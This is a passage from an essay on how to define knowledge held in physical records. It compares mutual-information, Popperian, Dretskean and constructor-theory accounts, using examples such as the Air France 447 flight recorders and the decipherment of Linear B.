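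Flint was not sure that these layers have any fundamental connection with knowledge. A mark that stays in place predicts its own future very well, so an ink map easily meets the definition, but so does a large scratch on a rock. In a closed deterministic system, we could also put every detailed configuration in its own group. The current group would then predict the next perfectly, and the photon imprints would count again. Flint presumably means to exclude this, since the groups are meant to allow prediction without the fine detail, but gives no rule for how coarse they have to be.

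### Why processing never adds bits

Flint moved on because of a counterexample, the data recorder. A computer that stores every image from a camera has a good abstraction layer. By the data processing inequality, its memory carries at least as much information about its surroundings as the memory of a computer that turns the same images into a model and then discards the images.

Write X for the layout of the track, D for the sensor data and M for a model that a program computes from the data. The program has no other access to the track. There are two ways to break down the information that D and M jointly carry about X:

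I(X; D, M) = I(X; D) + I(X; M | D) = I(X; M) + I(X; D | M)

The term I(X; M | D) is what the model adds for somebody who already has the data. It is zero, because the program got everything it has about the track from the data. Therefore

I(X; M) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | M)

Mutual information is never negative, so the model cannot carry more information than the data. It carries the same amount only if the data add no information once the model is known.

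The unreliable kart log shows why this is a strange measure of knowledge. Suppose the kart drives three laps and makes a separate log of each, and every entry has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Together, the three logs carry about 8.6 bits about the layout. A program then takes a majority vote at each corner and draws a map from the results. The map is wrong at only 2.8% of corners, far fewer than any single log, but it carries only about 8.2 bits because it doesn't record which votes were unanimous. If the program erases the logs to make room for the map, the region holds less information about the track than before, even though the program has worked out the layout more accurately.

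Flint describes replacing data with a model as always a net decrease on this measure. Strictly, it is never an increase, since a model that preserves everything relevant in the data carries just as much, and a machine that keeps the data alongside the model loses nothing. The inequality also doesn't apply if the program has another source of information. A programmer who had walked around the track could build some of its layout into the software, and the model might then carry more information than the sensor data. These qualifications don't help the definition much, because turning observations into a model somebody can act on should normally count as a gain in knowledge, and on this definition it can't unless new information enters along the way.

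The logical definitions have the same limitation. A program that follows fixed rules always produces the same model from the same data, so the model can't determine any fact about the track that the data don't determine.

### The case for keeping the definition

Some of Flint's readers thought that the counterexamples weren't counterexamples. Replying to Flint's opening post, duck_master argued that mutual information is "basically the right definition" of knowledge about the world. Someone who examined the rock down to its last particle for long enough could learn about human affairs from it, so duck_master accepts that the rock has that knowledge. In duck_master's view, the knowledge a rock has depends on the level at which we describe it. As a quantum object it has knowledge of human affairs, but as an ordinary lump with a certain composition and some visible fractures, it has knowledge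 only of its chemistry and roughly how it formed. This resembles Flint's abstraction layers, except that duck_master doesn't choose one level as the right one.

When another reader asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view, duck_master answered that an object always has some knowledge but can lack knowledge of a particular fact if the two are unrelated. This answer is reasonable. In the one-time pad example, sheet C has no information about the track.

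Mutual information covers only part of what we call knowledge, because it leaves out mathematics. The product of 384,384 and 20,201 is 7,764,941,184 in every possible world, so it has no entropy and nothing can have mutual information with it. The logical definitions wrongly imply that everything knows it, but duck_master learned the answer only by using a calculator. For abstract facts like this, duck_master would instead look at how an agent answers questions and places bets.

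Another reader defended mutual information as a starting point. They proposed defining knowledge in the most basic way possible, so that any physical object "knows about" an event if it has mutual information with it, and then building up to more demanding kinds. Information would be accessible to an object, relative to a goal, if it made the object better at achieving that goal. For example, if an event slightly rearranges a sleeping person's cells and they never notice, they have information about the event, but it isn't accessible for any significant goal. Flint liked the simplicity of this proposal but pointed out that it would require a definition of a goal in physical terms.

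Part of this disagreement is about which concept to call "knowledge". Flint accepts that somebody could extract facts about human affairs from the rock, and duck_master accepts that Flint needs a narrower concept, which duck_master suggested calling "actionable knowledge". The substantive difficulty is that defining knowledge as mutual information would give little help to an owner deciding whether to switch off the robot vacuum cleaner. Under that definition, the machine may contain a good deal of knowledge about its owners as soon as it has filmed them, and its plastic shell may contain some too.

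## Whether a record can hold knowledge that nobody has

A map in a watertight chest on the seabed still carries 2 bits about the harbor, although nobody ashore could say which bay it marks. Long before Flint's posts, philosophers disagreed about whether such a record contains knowledge or only something from which a reader could get knowledge. Karl Popper held that a book contains knowledge even if nobody ever reads it. Fred Dretske held that marks on paper can carry information by themselves, but that only something with beliefs can know anything.

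### Popper's libraries and unread tables

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) distinguishes three "worlds": physical objects, states of mind, and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Opponents of the third category usually say that a book is only a means for one mind to express its state and produce a similar state in another. Popper replies with two thought experiments. In both, a catastrophe destroys all our machines and tools, along with everything people have learned about making and using them. In the first, the libraries and our capacity to learn from them survive, and Popper expects civilization to get going again after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are gone too, and he expects no recovery for many millennia. People's minds start out in the same condition in both cases, so the difference must come from the libraries.

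This seems right, but Popper doesn't consider a third experiment, in which the libraries survive and people lose the capacity to learn from them. Recovery would presumably take about as long as in the second experiment. The thought experiments therefore show that libraries have much extractable content for survivors who can read, but they don't settle whether a library without readers contains knowledge.

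Popper argues more directly that a record can hold knowledge that nobody has. A wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left, and a bird's nest is still a nest if no bird ever lived in it. In the same way, a book that nobody reads is still a book. It doesn't even need a human author. Suppose a computer calculates and prints volumes of logarithms to 50 decimal places. The volumes are sent to libraries but are too cumbersome to use, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. According to Popper, each figure still contains objective knowledge.

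On this view, something is a book because somebody could understand or misunderstand it. If humans died out, visitors from space might find the tables and decipher them, and that possibility is enough. Popper admits that a book must be capable "in principle, or virtually" of being grasped by somebody, but he adds no further condition. The definition therefore still depends on a reader, though only a possible one. The sunken map meets this condition because being out of reach doesn't make it harder to understand.

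Whether somebody could decipher a set of marks depends on which readers we allow. Popper compares unread books to a nesting box in his garden, which birds ignored for some years until some blue tits started building in it and soon gave up. He says that whether the box is adequate is an objective question, whatever the birds do. That is true, but the answer depends on the kind of bird, since a box that suits a blue tit does not suit an owl. Similarly, if we allow a sufficiently powerful reader, even the rock orbiting the Earth might count as decipherable. Popper would probably exclude the rock on other grounds, since his third world depends on language that can describe things truly or falsely, and the rock's surface contains no descriptions.

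Popper's objective knowledge therefore differs from intrinsic content, although neither requires an actual reader. His third world includes false theories, so a map drawn from rumors, with the harbor in the wrong bay, belongs to it as much as an accurate map does. Such a map may carry no information about the coast. The logarithm tables, Popper's main example of knowledge without a knower, would score 0 bits because mutual information leaves out mathematics.

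Popper and Flint also differ on location. In his later lecture *Three Worlds*, Popper points out that editions of the Bible can differ greatly as physical objects and still be copies of one book if they contain the same text. If the ship's crew had left a copy of their map in port, the sinking would have removed a sheet of paper but none of the content. Flint asks where in a closed container knowledge is accumulating, which on Popper's view can only be a question about where the copies are.

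### Belief and luck

Popper aimed the 1968 lecture at "belief philosophers", from Descartes to Russell, who were mainly interested in people's beliefs and where they come from. Under the traditional definition of knowledge in this line of work, a navigator knows that the harbor is in the third bay if the navigator believes it, it is true, and the navigator has good reasons for the belief. Neither the map nor the kart's hard drive believes anything, so both fail the belief condition.

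This condition has some justification. If the ship turns toward the third bay, the navigator's belief helps explain the turn, but the map's accuracy doesn't unless somebody on board has read the map.

The other two conditions turned out not to be enough. In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases in which somebody has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. For example, suppose the navigator buys a chart from a firm with an excellent record. The printer used the wrong plate, so the chart shows a different coast, but that coast also happens to have its harbor in the third bay. The navigator's belief is true and reasonable, yet most people would deny that the navigator knows where the harbor is.

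### Dretske: information without belief

Dretske (1981), in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, dealt with such cases by replacing good reasons with information. In a summary of the book, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank if, given the reading, the probability that there is some gas is 1. This is close to the view-based definition of knowledge, except that the fact must be one that could have been otherwise, and it must be connected to the signal by a law rather than by coincidence. The misprinted chart carries no information about the harbor, because it would have shown the third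 bay wherever the harbor was.

In Jaeger's (2004) formulation, a subject knows that s is F if and only if the subject believes it and the information that s is F causes or sustains the belief. The word "sustains" covers a navigator whose guess about the bay is later supported by a good map.

For Dretske, information carried by ink or sound waves causes a belief when the pattern that carries the information causes the belief. His example is a friend who has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. The same knocks might frighten a fly or rattle the windows, but any knocks of similar loudness would have done so, and the information plays no part in those effects. If any knock at all would have made you believe that your friend was there, you don't know it, assuming that somebody else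 could have been at the door.

The hard drive on the kart has effects of the second kind. Its weight slightly changes how the kart corners, but a blank drive would weigh the same. Dretske says that information can be on a magnetic disk "whether or not anyone appreciates this fact". So the drive and the map both carry information without knowing anything, whereas the crew member who read the map before the ship sank knew where the harbor was.

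Dretske also distinguishes carrying information from recognizing something. If you glance around a room with 28 people in plain view, your visual experience contains the information that there are 28, but you don't believe that there are 28 because you didn't count. To recognize an apple as an apple, you have to discard information about its size, its color and the orange next to it. According to Dretske, a computer that only passed along the information it received would not recognize anything.

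Flint's objection to mutual information was that a machine can't gain any by replacing its raw data with a model and usually loses some. For Dretske, that loss is part of recognition. Unlike the data recorder, a kart that reduces a camera image to "left turn ahead" has recognized something, and it did so by discarding almost everything in the image. It is less clear whether the kart has a belief. Dretske describes beliefs as having "a hand on the steering wheel", which fits the planning kart, but he also says they are internal structures that acquire, through learning, the job of carrying certain information, and the kart didn't learn its rules if a programmer wrote them.

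The same idea of a job helps separate records from imprints. Blue ink on a map means water because people make and use maps that way, so a particular patch can be wrong. Engineers built the hard drive to store sensor readings, but nobody gave the computer's metal case the job of recording photons. However, an object's job depends on its history and use, and the person testing a region of Flint's container may have no access to either.

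### The demand for certainty

Dretske's definition is strict because it requires a probability of 1. Under it, as under the view-based definition, the unreliable kart log carries no information about how any corner turns, even though it has 5.3 bits of mutual information with the layout. The fallible cartographer's map also doesn't carry the information that the harbor is in any particular bay.

One of Dretske's reasons for requiring a probability of 1 is that information should survive copying. Suppose 0.91 were enough. An apprentice copies the captain's map and gets the harbor right with a probability of 0.91, and a second apprentice copies the copy with the same reliability. If the errors are independent, the last sheet agrees with the original only about 83% of the time, so the information is lost even though each apprentice met the 0.91 standard. Another reason is that lower thresholds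 seem arbitrary. If somebody draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know from that alone that the ball is red, and it is hard to see what higher probability short of 1 would change that.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, considers the requirement of probability 1 a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. The obvious objection is that nothing in the real world has a probability of exactly 1. Dretske replies that when we judge whether an instrument is working, we treat certain conditions as fixed and ignore possibilities such as its spring turning to putty. He accepts that this choice is partly pragmatic. His reply works for a good fuel gauge but not for a log known to fail one time in ten, because its failures are a real possibility. Mutual information is more useful for such records, because it counts the 5.3 bits available to the engineer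 who takes the drive out of the kart, whereas Dretske's requirement counts none.

The information a record carries also depends on the receiver's knowledge k. To somebody who already has the key, but to nobody else, the sheet of coded turns from the one-time pad carries the information that the third corner turns left. Dretske describes this as a minor concession that leaves information objective, because we can ask in turn what information the receiver's own knowledge came from. That seems fair, since whether a given receiver has the key is a matter of fact.

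### Information that keeps itself in existence

The physicist David Deutsch accepts Popper's view that knowledge needs no knowing subject and tries to give it a place in physics. His framework, constructor theory, concerns which transformations are possible. A constructor is something that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst can. Deutsch (2012) argues in *Constructor Theory* that information can also be a constructor. His example is the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved by replacing each plank as it decayed. Over enough generations, the planks, the citizens and the scroll with the blueprint are all replaced, but the information in the blueprint and the ideas that make people keep following it stay the same and keep the repairs going.

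For Deutsch, knowledge is information that, once it has a physical form in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to stay in physical form. Genes are an example, because they help build organisms that copy them. In *Constructor Theory of Life*, Marletto (2014) argues that if the laws of physics contain no ready-made designs for living things, every accurate constructor must contain knowledge in the form of a recipe.

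On this account, a map's content helps explain why the map survives while the ship is afloat. The crew keep the map dry, and might copy it, because it helps them find the harbor. If it showed the wrong bay, they would sooner or later correct it or throw it away. Once the map is on the seabed, its content no longer affects how long it lasts. A wrong map in the same chest would last just as long as a right one, because survival there depends only on the chest and the ink.

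The sunken map may still be knowledge. Deutsch's definition includes the condition "in a suitable environment", and the seabed is presumably not one. The same information in a chart room would still tend to cause its own preservation. In *Finding Our Way*, an interview, Deutsch says that knowledge doesn't depend on any particular physical instance. On this reading, the sheet in the chest is a copy of some knowledge in a place where it can't have any effect. The definition then has the same gap as Popper's, because whether a record counts as knowledge depends on which environments are suitable, and for a map those are mostly environments with people who can read it.

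A record's persistence is also an uncertain guide to its accuracy. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to copy it may survive for decades, while a smuggler may burn a map of a secret cove because it is accurate. In the interview, Deutsch adds that knowledge must contain something true and useful about the world, which would rule out the chain letter's threat. But this requires the record to match the world, and self-preservation was supposed to help explain that match.

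Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026), in *Tests of constructor theory*, describe the theory of knowledge as under development. They stress that knowledge is more than stored information, because it must be able to cause or prevent transformations. They propose testing the link between knowledge and persistence by exposing organisms or artificial self-maintaining systems to heat, radiation or other disturbances, and measuring how fast the organisms or systems deteriorate. They predict that those that deteriorate more slowly in noisy conditions contain more knowledge.

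This would test something only if experimenters could measure knowledge separately from persistence, since otherwise the result would follow from the definition. Marletto and colleagues suggest several stand-ins for knowledge, including algorithmic complexity and the capacity to correct errors. Neither seems ideal, because a long random string has very high algorithmic complexity but no use, and the capacity to correct errors is close to being a form of resistance to damage. Another of their suggestions, the amount of information needed to reproduce a system's maintenance processes, looks more promising. They outline the experiments only in general terms.

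### Flint's complaint and a defense

Flint reviewed the philosophical literature near the end of the series and found it "extremely disappointing". Flint complained that philosophers focus too much on what people mean when they say "I know" or "I believe", and too little on the phenomenon itself. Flint also objected that they all start from subjects who have beliefs, and that apparently nobody tries to start from a mechanistic universe. The literature was also of little help to Flint in judging whether a trained machine understands more than its developers expected. Flint relied mainly on an encyclopedia article and invited corrections from people who know the field better.

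A defender could start with Dretske, who did what Flint says nobody was doing. Dretske objected that starting with fully developed minds that interpret signals assumes what we wanted to explain. His theory starts with lawful connections between physical events, which existed before there were any minds, and tries to build belief and knowledge out of them. Popper had told philosophers in 1968 that their focus on the knowing subject was a mistake. Other work relies more on evidence about brains and animals than on how words are used. *Three levels of naturalistic knowledge*, for example, combines accounts of knowledge from neuroscience, cognitive psychology and the study of animal behavior.

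The defender could add that the stories about words help with Flint's own problem. The misprinted chart matches the coast by luck, and someone who inspected only the chart and the coast would see nothing wrong. Gettier's cases raise the question of whether the record would have been different if the world had been, and anyone who claims that knowledge is accumulating in a shipping container has to answer it.

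Still, the defense doesn't answer Flint's complaint about trained machines. On Dretske's theory, a machine knows a fact if the relevant information causes a belief, and a belief is a structure with a certain learned role. But the theory gives no method for finding such a structure among a billion numbers when we don't know the code.

### Disagreements about the word and about the world

Popper and Dretske could agree on every physical detail of the sunken map. Its marks depend on the coast, nobody now has a belief because of them, and a diver who opened the chest could learn where the harbor is. Popper would say the map contains objective knowledge, and Dretske would say it carries information. Examining the map further would not show that either of them is right. Popper seems to see this, since he says that whether he is entitled to call the figures in the unread tables "knowledge" is "of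 no interest", though he does think it matters to distinguish the two senses of the word.

Much of the dispute about group knowledge seems similar. Alexander Bird, a philosopher of science, imagines a Dr. N. who publishes a result in a reputable journal and then dies, and everyone else later forgets the result. Bird says the scientific community still knows it, because anybody can look it up. But if the reclusive Dr. Q. dies and leaves an unpublished result in a drawer, Bird says the community never knew it. *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?* summarizes his view as saying that a group can know something that none of its members knows. Bird still requires a knower, but he allows it to be a community with a library, much as some philosophers count a notebook as part of the memory of Otto, an imagined man who relies on one. On Bird's view, the sunken map is like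 Dr. Q.'s unpublished result. Someone who thinks only individuals know things can still agree with Bird about who could find each result.

Other disagreements would remain even if everybody stopped using the word "knowledge". Popper predicts that a civilization without its libraries would need many millennia to recover, and this could be false. Marletto and colleagues predict that organisms with more elaborate maintenance information withstand noise better. How somebody made the map determines whether its ink would have been in a different place if the harbor had been in a different bay. Flint's worry about the robot vacuum cleaner would also remain, because what we call the machine's recordings doesn't affect whether any part of it can read them.

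## Getting to the record and reading it

Before an agent can decode a record, it needs physical access. It has to find the region, reach it, and have an instrument, such as an eye or a memory reader, that responds to the region's state. That state also has to last until the reading is finished.

Most failures to reach or read the sunken map do not change its intrinsic content. A crew may not know where the ship sank, or may be unable to work at that depth. A diver may reach the chest in total darkness without a lamp. In each case the map still has 2 bits about the harbor, but the extractable content is zero for that crew, though perhaps not for a better equipped one. But if the ink washes off, or the wet paper falls apart when the diver unfolds it, the content is lost and better equipment cannot recover it.

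Suppose a crew has a 50% chance of finding the wreck, an 80% chance of raising the chest once they find it, and, independently, a 75% chance that the ink is still legible. They get a readable map with probability 0.3. If a failed attempt tells them nothing about the harbor, the expedition yields on average

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 2 bits = 0.6 bits

Only the 75% affects the intrinsic content, which averages 1.5 bits for a sheet in that condition. The other two figures describe the crew and its equipment.

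### The flight recorders of Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft carried two recorders. One could store at least 25 hours of about 1,300 flight parameters, and the other at least two hours of cockpit sound, according to the French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012).

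Finding them took almost all of the next two years. Each recorder had a beacon that should have sent sound pulses for at least 30 days. Two towed listening devices passed near the wreck on June 22 and 23 and detected nothing. Sonar searches in the summer of 2009 and the spring of 2010 covered more than 7,000 square kilometers, also without success.

The investigators knew that the aircraft had come down within 40 nautical miles of its last reported position, a circle of about 17,000 square kilometers. The debris turned out to cover roughly 600 by 200 meters. If every patch of that size in the circle had been equally likely, identifying the right one would have taken about 17 bits. The recorders held far more information than that in their 25 hours of flight data, but they could not supply the 17 bits needed to locate the debris.

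In July 2010 the BEA asked a team of search analysts for a probability map of the wreck's location. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they treated the silent beacons. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of having survived the crash, and the sensors a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within range. Allowing for the possibility that both beacons failed together, they put the overall chance of detection at 77%. Because the search had detected neither beacon, they cut the weight of each location within range to 23% of its previous value, then rescaled the total to 1. They still doubted the beacons, so they also drew a second map assuming neither had worked, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that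 the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area as already searched.

On April 2, 2011, about a week into a new search, sonar images from an underwater vehicle showed the debris at a depth of 3,900 meters. A remotely operated vehicle raised the data recorder's memory unit on May 1 and the voice recorder on May 3, and both reached the BEA's laboratory on May 12.

Nobody knew whether the data had survived. AVweb's *Air France 447 CVR Recovered* reported at the time that such recorders are designed to withstand only 30 days of immersion. A BEA conference paper (2012) describes a discouraging precedent from another 2009 crash, near the Comoros. Searchers found recorders of the same type within 40 days and at only about 1,000 meters, but corrosion had badly damaged parts of the memory boards. The investigators saved almost all of that data, but only with exceptional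 effort. The deep Atlantic water was colder and less salty, and the first board from flight 447 looked almost new.

The laboratory removed the data recorder's protective layers, cleaned its memory board and dried it in an oven for 36 hours. The investigators compared the board's electrical properties with those of reference boards, read each memory chip separately, and then extracted the data with the manufacturer's equipment. The laboratory dried the voice recorder's two boards for 42 hours and then replaced several broken components. The first download was a few dozen seconds too short and did not end with the crash. The pointers that mark where the recording begins and ends were inconsistent, so the investigators read the chips directly, worked out the correct pointers and put the sound back in order.

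Other devices on the aircraft did worse. The airline used a separate, unprotected recorder for its own analyses, and the crash damaged its disk so badly that ordinary methods could not read it. The only readable zone likely to contain flight data covered one second in every hundred. In two flight control computers, one memory component had been torn out and another had short-circuited, and the investigators gave up on both. When nobody can read part of a disk, its intrinsic content may be gone, or it may still be there in a form that no available instrument can detect, and the people trying to read it may be unable to tell which.

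### What stayed the same, and for whom things changed

After the recording stopped, the data stored in the two protected recorders stayed the same. Moisture got into the boards and components broke, but the pattern that depended on the flight survived. The intrinsic content about the flight was therefore constant for 23 months, although nobody could be sure of this until they had read the chips.

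The investigators could extract almost none of the content until the spring of 2011, and nearly all of it by the middle of May. Before then, they had some of the information from 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically by satellite in its last minutes. These pointed to inconsistent speed measurements, and the recorders later confirmed what investigators had concluded from them. But according to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), there had been no hope of fully understanding the accident without the recorders.

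The public had to wait longer and still does not have everything. Legal restrictions can keep people from reading a record, as physical barriers can. When a book printed part of the cockpit transcript in October 2011, the BEA condemned the disclosure as a violation of European law, according to its web page *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*.

The pilots are the closest match to the kart's controller. Ice crystals had probably blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into a stall that the crew never recognized. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, becomes too large. The data recorder stored that angle, which at times exceeded 40 degrees, but the cockpit did not display it directly. A stall warning gave the pilots some of the relevant information, but the aircraft held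 a more detailed record of the problem than they could read.

### How much "could" allows

In 2010 the investigators were already searching the part of the ocean where the wreck lay, with underwater vehicles of the type that later found it, but they didn't know where within that area to look. They could read the recorders only in the sense that someone who doesn't know the combination can open a lock, since a few turns of the dial would do it. Any figure for extractable content therefore has to specify whether the agent's other knowledge stays fixed. If it does, the recorders had almost no extractable content for the BEA in 2010. If we allow better planning, they had a good deal, because Stone and colleagues think a Bayesian approach could have led to the wreck up to a year earlier.

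The map raises the same problem, because a crew with a salvage ship could read it. If "could" allows any amount of help, every record whose state survives is extractable by somebody, and extractable content becomes the same as intrinsic content. If it allows only what the agent will actually do, extractable content becomes the same as the content the agent uses, and the crew member who stays in the hammock can get nothing from the map. A useful definition needs a limit between these extremes.

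One option is to limit effort, measured in time, money or computation. The right limit would depend on the purpose of the search. In May 2010, Airbus and Air France each agreed to pay 1.5 million euros for a few more weeks of searching, but few sailors would spend that much to locate a harbor.

Another option is to limit how much of the world may change. One of Flint's readers suggested allowing only small changes to the record or the agent, such as moving the map onto the ship. But it is hard to decide what counts as small. Bringing the map up moves only a sheet of paper, but it may take a fleet. For the kart, a short cable would connect the drive to the controller, but the controller would not use the data until somebody rewrote its program. It would then arguably be a different agent.

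The permitted changes also must not supply the answer from elsewhere. A salvage ship could probably find the harbor by sailing along the shore, at a fraction of the cost of raising the chest. If we credited the map with everything the crew knew at the end of the expedition, we would be including what they had seen from the deck. This also helps explain why people searched so long for the recorders from flight 447, since nobody could repeat the flight the way a ship can resurvey a coast.

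### Why the sunken map seems to count anyway

Most people are willing to call the sunken map knowledge without asking whether a salvage ship could reach it. According to Charlie Steiner, this is because maps are normally legible to nearby agents. In the discussion of Flint's opening post, Steiner argued more generally that we talk about knowledge as part of modeling systems as agents, and that how we should apply such a model depends on the context and our own perspective.

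Flight recorders fit this explanation well. The pilots cannot consult them in flight, yet it sounds natural to say that the recorders of flight 447 contained knowledge of how it crashed. Regulations require airlines to carry them, and laboratories have the equipment to read them. Steiner's explanation also implies that the kart's hard drive would seem much more like knowledge if a racing team downloaded its data after every lap, even though nothing on the kart had changed, and this seems plausible.

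The judgment could still be wrong. A banknote on the seabed seems like money because banknotes are normally spendable, but nobody can buy anything with it there. The result also depends on how we classify the object. We would judge a map in a sunken ship legible to agents nearby if we classed it simply as a map, since most maps are, but not if we classed it with other maps in sunken ships.

### Whether physical obstacles should matter

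Chloe Thompson proposed that complexity should reduce the knowledge we ascribe to a record, but physical obstacles should not. Flint required information to be useful and accessible, and Thompson took this to mean that an agent must be able to use the information, whether or not the agent cares about it. Thompson excluded physical obstacles because of the intuition that a map on the seabed still contains knowledge.

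If Steiner is right, that intuition may come from expecting a reader, so the proposal needs other support. A better argument is that physical obstacles are unrelated to what a record contains. Opening a safe takes the same work whether the sheet inside is an accurate map, a false one or blank, and raising the recorders would have taken as much work if their chips had been empty. Complexity, by contrast, depends on how the marks relate to the question somebody wants to answer. Leaving out physical obstacles also means that locking a chart room doesn't reduce the knowledge in its maps.

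An agent deciding what to do, however, has to both get to the record and read it. Getting the recorders of flight 447 took 23 months and several expeditions, but the BEA says that understanding what had happened took only hours once the data were available. Working out why took until the final report in July 2012, and responsibility is still in dispute. A Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of manslaughter in May 2026, and both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). A measure that counted only complexity would give the recorders the same score on the seabed as in the laboratory, and would leave out most of the difficulty of learning what had happened.

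The two kinds of obstacle are also hard to separate in practice. To find the wreck, the searchers needed both ships and a calculation that covered 75,000 possible positions. The voice recorder had a cracked capacitor, which is a physical fault, and inconsistent pointers, which the investigators corrected by analysis. Reassembling a map torn into a thousand pieces involves both moving paper and working out where each piece goes.

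It seems better to give separate figures for access and complexity than to drop one of them. Someone planning a salvage expedition mainly needs the access figure, while someone writing software to analyze the recovered data mainly needs the complexity figure.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have also asked how good access must be before a record counts as part of what a person believes. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, compare two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions in the same way that Inga's memory guides hers.

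Clark and Chalmers don't count everything in a person's records as that person's beliefs. They count what is in Otto's notebook because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he finds. They suggest, more tentatively, that his having consciously accepted the information in the past also matters.

Access can be interrupted. Otto can't read the notebook in the shower or in the dark, but he can keep his beliefs at those times, as Inga keeps hers when she falls asleep. Access can also be somewhat inefficient. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. Lucy still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street if she can get at the information, but they would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle for it and often failed. Clark adds in *Memento's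 Revenge* that a book in his home library would not count.

By these standards, a chart that the navigator constantly uses might be part of the navigator's memory, but the sunken map could not be part of anyone's. The kart's drive doesn't qualify either, even though it is next to the controller, because the controller always acts without reading it.

Using a record requires trust as well as physical access. A crew that raises the map and reads it may still decide not to steer by it if they suspect a forgery. The BEA's investigators treated the recordings as evidence, rather than accepting them automatically as Otto accepts his notebook, which he treats as memory. They checked that the contents of the memory chips were consistent and matched the alarms on the two recordings against each other.

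According to Clark, the most common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the museum's location when he looks it up. Clark replies that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory contains the address, consulting it and then learning where the museum is. We don't, because Inga normally just uses her memory without having beliefs about it. Otto is so accustomed to his notebook that he uses it in the same way, so adding a belief about the notebook complicates the explanation without improving it.

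This reply is persuasive in Otto's case, but it weakens as access gets harder. In 2010 the BEA believed that the recorders would help explain the crash, and we need that belief to make sense of the months it spent looking for them. The investigators had a belief about where the answer was, but not yet the answer itself. Otto would be in the same position if his notebook fell off a ferry. He might remember that the address was in it, but he would no longer believe that the museum was on 53rd Street, even if the ink survived on the seabed.

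## The code a reader needs

Suppose a crew raises the chest and finds the map dry and its lines sharp, but the cartographer used a private shorthand. The crew can copy every mark exactly and still not know which bay has the harbor. They have physical access to the map but lack a decoder, which is a rule or program that turns a region's state into statements about the world. People rarely notice their own decoders because they learned their script and the usual map symbols long ago. Some ancient scripts remain unread mainly because no one has a decoder for them.

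### Linear B: fifty years of legible tablets

Arthur Evans began excavating at Knossos, on Crete, in 1900 and found thousands of inscriptions, many in a script he named Linear B. Nobody could read it until 1952. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* describes what scholars knew before then. The script has 87 phonetic signs, which is too many for an alphabet and too few for a system with a sign for every word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. Other signs were pictures of goods, animals and people. A scholar could see that a tablet was about horses, or guess that a word beside a picture of a person was a name or title, without being able to pronounce anything on it.

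So the tablets had a little extractable content before anyone deciphered them. Scholars did not know the language or the sounds of the signs. Decipherment also took longer because Evans published only a few of the inscriptions and the main edition of the Knossos tablets did not appear until 1952.

Part of the decoder came from the tablets themselves. Valid statistics on the signs became possible only after the American scholar Emmett Bennett worked out which shapes were variants of the same sign. Alice Kober of Brooklyn College compared words that differed by a single sign and showed that the language changed its word endings. Italian does this with *buono* and *buona*, which would be written in syllables as bu-o-no and bu-o-na. The last signs differ but share the consonant n. Kober could therefore begin a grid of signs that shared a consonant or a vowel, even though she knew none of the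 sounds.

The architect Michael Ventris extended the grid and added guesses from outside the tablets. One sign was probably the vowel a, because it was so common at the start of words. A related script from Cyprus, which scholars could already read, suggested that another sign was ni. Ventris also guessed that some words in headings were Cretan place names, and one fitted Amnisos, the harbor of Knossos, if its four signs were a-mi-ni-so. That gave him values for mi and so, and he could then use the grid to read another word as ?o-no-so, presumably Knossos. As he filled in more values, the words turned out to be Greek, although he had expected something like Etruscan.

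Ventris could have chosen values to suit the tablets he had already seen. A tablet from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, was a better test because nobody could read it until it was cleaned in 1953, after his announcement. His values gave ti-ri-po-de, Greek for two tripods, and a picture of a three-legged vessel and the numeral 2 appeared next to the word.

The table of sounds is short. If we already had a list of 87 syllables and only had to match them to the 87 signs, there would be 87! possible tables, and picking out the right one would take log₂ 87!, or about 440 bits, as much as 55 characters of ordinary computer text. According to Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, Ventris had values for only about two-thirds of the signs when he announced the decipherment, and nearly one-sixth are still uncertain or unknown, many because they are rare.

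Neither the marks on the Knossos tablets nor their intrinsic content about the palace's animals and workers changed between 1900 and 1953. The extractable content rose sharply, but only for people who had Ventris's table of the signs' sound values and knew Greek.

### Linear A: sounds without a language

Linear A is an older Cretan script, used from about 1800 to 1450 BC. It shares 60 core syllable signs with Linear B, according to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), so scholars can guess the sounds of much of it. A decoder for a script like this has to turn signs into sounds and then sounds into statements. Scholars can't do the second step for Linear A because they don't know the language.

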